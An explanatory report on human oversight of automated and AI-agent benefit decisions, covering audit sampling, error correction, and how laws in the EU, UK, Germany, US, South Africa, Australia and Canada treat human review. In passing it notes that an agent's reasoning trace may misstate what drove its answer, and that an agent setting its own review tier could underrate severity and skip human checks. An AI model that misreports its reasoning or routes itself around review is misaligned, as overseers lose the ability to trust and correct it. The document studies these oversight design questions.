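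People who appeal have usually understood the letter, kept their papers, and found the time or help to contest the refusal. Someone too ill to work may manage none of this, so errors about certificates of unfitness could be badly underrepresented. Michigan's auditor general reported in April 2016 that the state's unemployment agency needed to explain its fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People who don't know what they are accused of can't easily disprove it. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received.

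A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the system made a mistake, because the claimant may have brought a document that nobody could have found earlier. The office should classify each successful appeal by the type of error, the provision, the deciding factor and the version of the rules or model. If an appeal succeeds because a clinic's certificate was missing, the office has reason to review every refusal that involved that clinic. To learn about people who never appeal, the auditor has to draw a random sample of uncontested refusals.

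### Correcting what the audit finds

When an auditor finds a wrongful refusal, the office can pay that claimant within days. Finding everyone else with the same problem is harder.

The auditor first traces the wrong result back to the element that produced it, then finds out why that element was wrong. "Certificate missing" is a symptom whose cause might be a faulty scanner at one contractor, a search tool that skips handwritten documents, or an instruction for the agent to stop reading once it finds one ground for refusal. Each of these causes affects a different set of people. While the auditor investigates, the office should hold new refusals that could share the fault and stop collecting any debts that depend on it.

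After dealing with the cases that the computer had decided alone, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed roughly 28,000 others in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had finished 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives averaged quarterly wages as a reason in 72% of the reversals. Robodebt rested on much the same mistake, but averaged annual income.

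These figures also show the danger of reviewing too narrow a set of cases. Had the agency reviewed only the fully automated cases, at least 6,872 wrong findings would have stood because an official had been involved. The office should search for everyone the cause of the error could have affected, regardless of who signed the determination.

With a deterministic system, the office can do this search exactly by running the corrected rules on the stored facts of every past case and listing the cases whose result changes. If the stored facts are wrong, as with the lost certificates, it has to search by the source of the fault instead, for example by listing everyone who named that clinic on the form. If an agent made the decisions, the auditor can search the logs for cases with the same feature, such as an unopened certificate, but an official then has to decide each case from scratch.

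The sample offers a rough check on whether the search has worked. In the stratified example, four errors among 100 cases suggested about 40 victims in a group of 1,000, though with so few errors the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 100. If the search finds only four people, it has probably missed some.

The office then reopens the cases, as far as its legal powers and time limits allow. It shouldn't wait for claimants to apply, since those who never appealed are unlikely to respond to a letter inviting them to. Officials decide each case under the law that applied at the time, and pay what the claimant should have received. SNAP requires states to repay households that received too little and recover money from those that received too much. Recovery needs more care, because a family may have spent the money in good faith, relying on what an official told them.

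Paying arrears may not undo all the harm. Someone MiDAS wrongly accused could have lost a tax refund and paid penalties and interest as well as the original benefit, so the office has to trace every later action that relied on the wrong determination. It should cancel debts, withdraw any fraud marker it has shared with other agencies, and tell the claimant in plain words what went wrong and how it calculated the repayment.

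The office then adds the case to the tests that each new version of the system must pass before it goes into use. A few months later, the auditor draws a new sample from the group the fault affected, including some people whose cases the office has already corrected.

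## What the law requires of human review

An office that finds and repairs its errors in this way can still act unlawfully, because many legal systems also regulate whether software may issue a determination without a person. Some rules give people rights against decisions made without human involvement. Others set requirements for the system or specify which officials must decide. None of the rules below requires validation, so an office that compares an agent's reasoning with a reference does so for accuracy or to meet a more general duty.

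Suppose an official signs 300 automated refusals of the invented benefit in each seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Without breaks, she has 90 seconds for each. Whether her signature makes them count as human decisions in law depends on the country.

### European Union: decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. The article covers any software that processes personal data, so it applies to simple deterministic systems as well as to agents.

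The right has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefit office will normally need such a law. The conditions are stricter for health data, such as a certificate of unfitness for work. A decision based on that certificate can be solely automated only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest set out in law, and the office must have safeguards in either case.

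The office therefore has two lawful options. The first is approval, where an official decides before the refusal takes effect. The second is for software to decide under a statute, with an official reviewing the case if the claimant asks. Like an audit, that review comes after the decision, but it covers only one case and depends on the claimant knowing to request it.

Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 describe when a person's approval of an automated decision counts as real. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture doesn't count, and neither does routinely applying a computer's result without having any actual influence on it.

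The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would struggle to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

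The case involved two companies, but its reasoning also seems to apply to a single office where software proposes a refusal and an official signs it. The court did not specify exactly how heavily the official must rely on the output before her signature no longer counts as human review. A high rate of agreement with the software does not by itself show how heavily she relies on it. Records of which documents she opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

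Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. The member states agreed their position on that revision on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing text still applies.

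### What the claimant can ask to have explained

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract costing €10 a month.

The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

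For the invented benefit, the explanation could be one sentence: "We refused your claim because we have no certificate of unfitness for work, but you would have been exempt if we had one covering March." With a deterministic system, the office can produce this explanation reliably by changing one fact and running the rules again.

An agent makes the duty harder to meet because the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and an agent's reasoning trace may leave out what led to its answer. An office that copies the trace into a letter may therefore send a clear but untrue explanation.

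### The AI Act, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to risk. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, but it doesn't include tax assessment.

Three articles matter most to an overseer:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
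| 12 | The supplier | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | The supplier | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | The agency that uses it | Overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need, and the agency keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't require the overseer to approve each determination, so a supervisor who watches many cases and can halt any of them may be enough if the risks allow it. Articles 12 and 26 provide for some of the records an audit needs, but the six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Michigan's fraud system ran unattended for 22 months, so an office that deleted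 its logs after six months would have lost most of the evidence.

The Act may not cover deterministic systems. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. But the preamble includes some systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so determining whether the Act covers a more elaborate rules engine may require legal advice. The Act clearly covers agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that they meet every element of the definition, although the Act never uses "agent" as a legal category.

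These duties don't yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. They will now apply to benefits and migration systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply. Cuatrecasas reports that the amendment clarified who benefits from the grace period for older systems, so an agency should check whether its system qualifies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the core of the Act survives.

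Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a supplier follows an official standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard existed, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. The draft on logging and human oversight was still unfinished. Agents' behaviour can also change while they are in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace those changes, regardless of how many people oversee it.

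The legal scholar Melanie Fink argues that an overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act may be blamed for failures they could not prevent. For example, if an AI agent overlooks certificates in a file that the office never shows the official, she could still be blamed because her name is on the letters. The supplier could defend itself by showing that the override button worked.

The Act makes the supplier responsible for building a system that people can oversee, and the agency responsible for choosing, training and supporting those people. If either failed, the official isn't at fault, but someone has to prove the failure. A log entry showing that she pressed "approve" is much easier to produce than evidence of poor training. Similarly, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers can too easily pass liability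 to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm.

### United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (automated processing to evaluate someone's circumstances or behaviour). The legislation doesn't set a minimum review time or list documents the reviewer must read. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

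The new rules generally allow solely automated decisions, provided the claimant gets safeguards. Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so the certificate matters here too. The safeguards, in Article 22C, have applied since 5 February 2026. Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that they include information about the decision and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

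None of these safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. An agency could therefore reduce claimants' statutory rights by adding an official to the process. Other law still applies to that official's decision. For example, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers two AI tools under human rights law, public law, data protection law and the duty to promote equality.

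Huq argues that an older public law duty helps fill the gap. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He lost the case because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

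Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. For the official with 300 refusals, the right question is whether each claimant meets the work condition, not whether the software's answer looks plausible.

On the second point, Huq contends that an official who relies substantially on AI needs information about the system as well as the case. The inquiry should cover whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and should go further the more officials rely on it. In the benefit office, that could mean knowing how often the system's refusals are wrong, which kinds of case it handles badly, and when it was last tested. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly advises councils that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't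 explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

In applying the duty, courts mainly let the authority choose its inquiries. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this test is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once the authority relies heavily on it.

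That argument is strongest against an office with no test results. It is weaker if the office had a supplier's accuracy figure but never checked it, because a court might consider the inquiry poor but not irrational. The courts also say that good information matters more when the official's discretion is wide. A fixed threshold such as 80 hours leaves no discretion, so a claimant may do better with an ordinary appeal on the facts. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission has taken on a project on automated decisions by public bodies, so the law may develop further.

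### Germany: random selection before the assessment

German tax law is more specific about which cases a person has to see. Since 2017 the Fiscal Code has allowed software to issue a tax assessment on its own unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is an entry in the return's free-text field, where taxpayers can describe circumstances that the other fields don't cover.

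Tax offices may use risk filters to choose other returns for examination. The law attaches four conditions:

- officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases
- they check the points that the filter flags
- they can pick cases for full examination themselves
- the authorities regularly review whether the filter works

The tax authorities may keep the filter's details secret, because taxpayers who knew them could avoid its triggers.

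Random selection here resembles audit sampling, except that the official reviews each selected case before the assessment takes effect. The review can therefore prevent individual errors as well as help measure them. The statute doesn't specify how many random cases are enough.

Benefits fall under a separate provision of the Social Code. Software may decide alone if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, but the office must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. An office could not lawfully ignore an employer's letter about night shifts just because the form had no field for it. The general law on administrative procedure is stricter, allowing full automation only where another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

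### United States: who decides SNAP eligibility

The law governing SNAP mainly regulates who makes the decision. States must certify households using staff employed under merit system standards, meaning public employees hired and promoted on ability rather than political connections. The US Department of Agriculture has interpreted this to mean that only these employees may conduct the eligibility interview and make the final decision.

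The rule therefore requires at least approval before a household starts receiving benefits or is refused them. The department reads the rule as still allowing software to match data, calculate income and propose a result. But the statute doesn't specify how much of the file the employee has to read. It protects claimants more clearly from a decision by a private contractor's staff than from a public employee who accepts everything on the screen.

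In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare benefits. The person who decides must be impartial, rely on the law and the evidence presented, and give reasons. Recipients therefore get a second human decision after the notice and before they lose the payment, but only if they ask for it.

The other line of cases began with a dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the US Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the officer responsible must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift it first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision. Those cases concerned formal hearings on prices, so they don't directly govern a benefits office. But they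 show that claimants may find it hard to enforce a legal duty to consider the evidence if courts won't normally ask the official whether she did.

### South Africa: a court rejects automated vetting

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no other support. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and treated the automated decision as final in many cases. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and compared their details with government databases.

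The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. The system refused some people because it treated any bank deposit as income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else. Refused applicants could appeal only online.

Two organisations that campaign for economic justice challenged the scheme. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security.

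The judgment doesn't prohibit automation or require an official to approve each refusal. Requiring that approval would not have fixed the scheme's main fault, because an official who checked the output against the regulations would have seen a deposit, applied the same test and confirmed the refusal. To help, she would have needed the power to ask what the deposit was and to disregard it.

The government appealed, and Wits University reported on 24 August 2026 that the Supreme Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a High Court order, so the judgment is a warning to other agencies but not yet a settled rule.

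### Australia: a framework still to come

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, despite the Robodebt scandal. Individual statutes allow particular agencies to automate decisions. Social security law, for example, lets the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats them as decisions of the department's head. It doesn't require anyone to approve the output first. A claimant can ask an official to review the decision and then go to a tribunal, which decides the case afresh.

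The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* says that responses to a public consultation will inform that work. In July 2026 the government again listed the framework among its priorities, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

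Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, but it has not become law. She presents it as Australia's first mandatory framework in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and would require a human override for high-risk systems. Chaney also claims, in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), that new tools in aged care and disability support leave people little room to override the computer.

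From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require privacy policies to disclose when computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. It does not give claimants a right to a human reviewer.

Australia's reliance on review after the decision also puts pressure on the reviewers. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If claimants have to wait longer for a tribunal, even a generous right of review may come too late to help them pay their rent.

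Australian courts have also considered what counts as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on a debt. The majority held that the letter wasn't a decision, because nobody had gone through a mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The taxpayer therefore couldn't rely on it. One judge dissented, partly because agencies increasingly make decisions without that kind of human thought.

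### Three hundred refusals a day

Suppose the official sees the result and the recorded facts, has a working override button and knows nothing about the system's error rate. She spends 90 seconds on each refusal and rarely opens the file. The answers below apply the rules to this example, and a court could disagree.

| Rule | Are these human decisions? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | She can change the result but doesn't consider the relevant data, and the office draws strongly on the output |
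| EU, AI Act | The Act doesn't depend on the answer | It covers high-risk systems that inform a decision as well as those that make one |
| UK, Article 22A | Probably not | Her involvement is hard to call meaningful, although the law sets no minimum |
| Germany, Social Code | It matters little for routine cases | Software may decide these alone, but 90 seconds may be too short for a case that needs an official |
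| US, SNAP | Yes, on paper | A merit employee made the final decision, and the statute sets no depth of review |
| South Africa | Her signature would probably not save the scheme | An unconstitutional test remains unconstitutional when an official applies it |
| Australia | Probably, if she reaches a conclusion of her own | *Pintarich* asks for a mental process but doesn't say how thorough it must be |

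A court relying on the average of 90 seconds could overestimate or underestimate the review a particular case received. Suppose 280 of the refusals concern people who plainly worked too few hours and claimed no exemption, and she spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 140 minutes and leaves 310 for the other 20 cases, or more than 15 minutes each. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so those 20 could be human decisions while the 280 are automated. The office would need logs for individual cases to prove this.

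Now suppose the office hires more staff and gives her only 30 refusals a day. She has 15 minutes for each, opens the file and sometimes overrides the software. In both the EU and the UK, her refusals would probably count as human decisions. Her claimants would get a better review before the refusal but lose the special right to demand human intervention afterwards. They would have only ordinary appeals, unless the office chose to offer that intervention anyway.

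## Choosing and combining the three forms

Giving an official 15 minutes for each refusal instead of 90 seconds takes ten times as many staff hours. The best use of those hours depends on which errors the system makes, because each form of oversight reveals only some kinds.

### Which errors each form shows

The table assumes that an approver sees the facts with their sources, a validator compares an agent's reasoning with encoded rules, and an auditor decides a random sample of cases from scratch and contacts the claimants.

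| Error | Approval | Validation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact error, isolated | Only if she checks the source or asks the claimant | Only if the agent and the reference use different sources | Only if the sample includes the case |
| Fact error, systematic | Only if the office compares overrides across cases | Only if the agent and the reference use different sources | Shows it, unless it is rare |
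| Encoding error, isolated | Only if the result looks odd enough for her to read the regulation | Only if the agent departs from the wrong rule | Only if the sample includes the case and the auditor works from the law |
| Encoding error, systematic | Hides it | Only if the agent keeps departing from the wrong rule | Only if the auditor works from the law |
| Application error, isolated | Only if she works out the case herself | Shows it, where the reference covers the rule | Only if the sample includes the case |
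| Application error, systematic | Only if the office compares overrides across cases | Shows it, where the reference covers the rule | Shows it, unless it is rare |
| Interpretation error, isolated | Only if she reads the term against the claimant's circumstances | Only if the reference sends the term to an official | Only if the sample includes the case |
| Interpretation error, systematic | Only if she does not share the misreading | Only if the reference does not share the misreading | Only if the auditor does not share the misreading |

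A reviewer who approves outputs will miss systematic encoding errors because the wrong results look like the correct ones around them, as with the code that refused every childless claimant who had a certificate. An error that affects only one claimant may produce a result strange enough that the reviewer checks the regulation.

If a system repeatedly loses certificates, a reviewer might correct one case on Monday and a colleague another on Thursday. Each error looks like a clerical slip until someone compares the two. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, therefore asks whether the office records and analyses every override.

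Validation can expose an error in an encoded rule when an agent that reads the regulation correctly keeps contradicting that rule. If the agent relies on the encoded rules for its answer, it won't contradict them, and the error stays hidden.

Audit is weak against isolated errors, because a random sample will probably miss any particular claimant, who would do better to appeal.

All three forms of oversight can miss the same error when the office consistently misinterprets a regulation. If its guidance says that "can provide the care" means "lives at the same address", the approver and the auditor will both accept the wrong answer, and that answer will match the reference. To catch the error, someone who hasn't absorbed the guidance, such as a tribunal member or a claimant's lawyer, has to read the regulation.

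### Five questions, in order

The first question is what the law requires, because an office can't set that aside for convenience. The second is how much harm a wrong decision could do, because that determines how useful a late correction would be. The remaining questions are about what is feasible.

1. Does the law require a person before the decision? If it does, audit alone is unlawful, and an official must decide each case, with or without validation to help her. If it doesn't, all three forms remain open.
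2. Can the harm be undone, and how fast? Arrears may repair a refusal that lasts a week, but they won't recover a home that the family lost in the third month. Slow or lasting harm favours approval or validation. Harm that the office can reverse within days makes audit more acceptable.
3. Is there a reference that covers most cases? If so, validation can direct officials to the few lines that need them. Otherwise the office has to build a reference or choose between approval and audit.
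4. How many terms need judgement? Suppose each such term needs an official's attention in 20% of cases, independently of the others. One term sends 20% of cases to a person, three send 49%, and six send 74%. With many such terms, validation saves little time, and the office might as well have an official decide every case.
5. How many cases are there per reviewer? The office should start with how long a proper check takes. Three officials with 1,200 hours a year each for reviewing can give 20 minutes to 10,800 cases. If the office has 20,000, it needs validation, audit, or approval for only part of the caseload.

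The law may require an official to decide every refusal even when the caseload leaves her only 90 seconds for each. Validation can save her some time by marking the lines that need attention, but she still has to decide the case. If she still has too little time, the office needs more staff or fewer automated refusals.

An office may also have no reference and few reviewers for refusals that could cause lasting harm. It can sometimes reduce the harm instead of adding reviewers. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. The paper describes "write staging", in which an agent's output remains a draft until someone confirms it. A benefit office could similarly send a proposed refusal and keep paying for three weeks while the claimant responds. This won't help new claimants, who have no payment to continue,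 or people who can't understand the letter.

### A comparison on 20,000 cases

All the figures in this example are invented. A system decides 20,000 claims and gets 600 wrong.

| Form | What the reviewers do | Hours | Wrong at the end | Errors corrected before they take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Spend six minutes on every case, catch 40% of the errors and overturn 1% of the right outputs | 2,000 | 554 | 240 |
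| Validation | Spend half an hour on each of 2,000 flagged cases, which contain 420 of the errors; correct 80% of those and overturn 1% of the right outputs | 1,000, plus building the reference | 280 | 336 |
| Audit | Spend an hour on each of 300 sampled cases, find one fault behind half the errors, and reopen the affected cases | 300, plus reopening | 300 | 0 |

Approval does badly because officials introduce 194 errors while correcting 240. That removes a net 46 errors in 2,000 hours, or about 43 hours per error, compared with about three hours per error for validation. Of the 280 errors that remain after validation, 180 were in cases the software never flagged, 84 were in flagged cases but the official missed them, and 16 are new.

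Audit takes the least time, but people affected by an error have to wait for the audit before it can be corrected. If the determinations are spread evenly over a year and the audit comes at the end, the average wait is six months, plus the time it takes to reopen a case.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Approvers who still overturn 1% of correct outputs would have to catch about 86% of the errors to match validation. If they never overturned a correct output, catching 53% would be enough.

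Validation depends on how well the software flags errors. If it flagged 2,000 cases at random, they would contain about 60 errors, and the office would be left with 571 wrong determinations, more than with approval. The reference may also contain the fault that caused some of the errors, which is more likely than random flagging but does less damage. If that fault caused half the errors, the software would flag none of those 300 but still flag 70% of the rest. Validation would then leave about 450 errors, and an audit by someone who works from the law would do better.

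Auditing works well only when many errors share a cause. If all 600 errors were unrelated, a sample of 300 decisions would contain about nine of them, and correcting those would leave 591. In the original example, auditing would beat validation only if a single fault caused more than 320 of the errors.

The choice also depends on how many cases an office handles. If the reference takes 1,500 hours to build, the office recovers that time after 30,000 cases, because validation saves three minutes per case compared with approval. An office with 2,000 claims a year would need 15 years, and the law would probably have changed by then. Such an office might still build the reference for the sake of accuracy.

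Approval would raise the number of errors from 200 to 318 if the system were wrong only 1% of the time, but would cut it from 2,000 to 1,380 if the system were wrong 10% of the time. Approval therefore seems most useful for bad systems, but the EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

### Combining the forms

Many offices could let software issue grants and have officials decide the cases it would refuse. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 outputs are refusals, and these contain 400 of the 600 errors. In the 2,000 hours that allowed six minutes for every case, officials can now spend half an hour on each refusal. If they catch 80% of the wrongful refusals and overturn 1% of the correct ones, 80 wrongful refusals remain and there are 36 new wrongful grants. With the 200 wrongful grants that nobody reviewed, the total is 316 errors,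 compared with 554 when officials had to approve every output.

The office has to define "refusal" carefully. Closing a claim as incomplete has the same effect on the claimant as refusing it. A payment of $200 to someone entitled to $300 is partly a refusal, although the software records it as a grant. Wrongful grants also do harm if the office later demands the money back.

Routing by risk sends cases to officials according to their features as well as their outcome. When an official receives a case because of a feature, such as high housing costs, that *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* links to missing data, the official should ask the claimant about the missing fact, since rereading the file won't reveal it.

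Reported changes are another good reason to involve a person. USDR, a US nonprofit that helps governments with technology, says in its guidance *Surface potential issues tied to client updates* that 29% of the dollar value of agency-caused errors in one state in 2025 came from reported changes or periodic reports about income, household members and housing costs. Change reports looked identical to new applications on the computer system, so workers often took them for duplicates.

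Audit can then cover the cases that no person saw, as well as the approvers' work. After validation in the original example, 180 errors remain in unflagged cases. If one fault caused half of them and a 300-case audit found it, the office would have about 190 errors left after 1,300 hours of review. That is fewer errors than with either form alone, though the sample could miss the fault.

The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. Auditing 10% of 20,000 cases at an hour each would take 2,000 hours, the same time as approving all 20,000 at six minutes each. For an office with 500 cases, 10% is only 50 audits, too few to detect any but a very high error rate. It makes more sense to base the sample size on the error rate the office needs to detect.

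### Published tier schemes

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has sorted automated decision systems into four impact levels, from Level I, where the effects are slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement but requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government's 2024 draft amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept that division and proposed that, at Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

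The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire departments use to determine their level. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and Level III starts at 51% of that total. If a department earns at least 80% of the separate points for mitigation, such as consultation and privacy safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score.

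A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. The deduction reduces this to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. If the tool sets the level from the reduced score, as its guide implies, good answers about mitigation can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. Under the guide, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that hasn't investigated how long the harm lasts could get a lower level than one that has.

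The European Commission takes a stricter view of how human review affects a system's risk category under the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes Commission guidelines under which a provider can't make a system low risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The principle is sound for any tier scheme, because the tier is supposed to determine how much review the system needs.

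Canada's levels apply to a whole system, so a routine grant and a refusal that ends someone's only income get the same level. Other schemes sort individual tasks. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes sorting code that AI agents write at banks and similar firms into three tiers based on regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity.

Kang intends uncertain tasks to go to the strictest tier, but the published procedure checks for uncertainty too late. Before that check, it assigns any task that directly affects customers to the middle tier, unless the records mark the task as strategic. If someone wrongly recorded a change to a credit rule as non-strategic, the task would go to the middle tier even if the software had detected that the record was doubtful. A benefit office that adapts the scheme should put the uncertainty check first. The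 check would still miss records that are wrong but look certain, which Kang acknowledges as a limitation.

The scheme also lets work move to a lighter tier after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if it meets several other conditions. Twenty would be far too few for determinations, because a system that is wrong 3% of the time has a 54% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose the tier. In the paper's example, an agent rates a suspicious email as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71, so the finding goes to an analyst for a countersignature. If the agent underestimated the severity, the finding could skip that review. A benefit office should put the routing in separate code and, where possible, base it on data that the agent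 can't write. Neither Kang nor Fatouros and colleagues report results from a working deployment.

### What a confidence score can justify

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a sample routing rule for SNAP renewals, which recheck the eligibility of households already on food assistance. The agent may approve a renewal on its own if the software has detected no change of income and the model's confidence score is at least 0.92. If it has detected a change, the case goes to a caseworker. In the wider design, caseworkers also handle refusals and unusual cases. AWS sells the software and reports no results for the rule.

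A state probably couldn't use the rule as written, because USDA lists determining eligibility and benefit levels among the tasks that only merit-system employees may do. An agency that could legally use it would still have to decide what a score of 0.92 means.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Among 1,000 determinations with a calibrated score of 0.92, about 920 are right and 80 are wrong. If 0.92 is the threshold for automatic approval, fewer than 8% of all automatic approvals would be wrong, because those with higher scores have fewer errors. But a model's scores may not be calibrated, so the office has to decide a sample of closed cases again and compare the results with the scores. It has to repeat this test when the model changes.

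Scores that are calibrated overall can still be inaccurate for a particular group. Suppose 90% of households have steady wages, and the model is right about 99% of them. The other 10% have irregular hours, and the model is right about only 70% of them. A score of 0.96 for every household would be accurate on average, but the software would approve the second group's renewals automatically and get 30% of them wrong.

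The score also can't account for facts that never reached the file. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from an association of US human services agencies, says some errors occur because a household doesn't realise it must report a temporary rise in income. That household would pass the test of "no income change detected", and the facts on file might justify the model's high confidence. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports a survey of state agencies which found that mistakes seemed to come equally from recipients and administrators, so the gap is unlikely to be minor.

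AWS's sample rule also checks only for changes in income. A renewal with a new household member or a lower rent could therefore go through automatically, even though some of the errors USDR describes involved household and housing changes.

Officials can reasonably use a confidence score to choose which cases to review first, because even a badly calibrated score may rank the riskiest cases among the lowest. The score can justify skipping human review only when audits of cases with similar scores show an acceptable error rate and the harm from the remaining errors is easy to reverse. EDPS recommends showing scores to operators but warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases. A system may calculate that its confidence is low and still proceed if nobody has programmed it to stop.

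Safin and Balta describe a public body that replaced a compulsory check with a confidence threshold. Its software sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Once the expected number of misdirected documents was low enough, staff reviewed only documents with low confidence scores. That seems reasonable because an employee who receives the wrong document can notice and forward it, whereas a claimant who receives the wrong amount may not realise it.

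### When reviewers rely on one another

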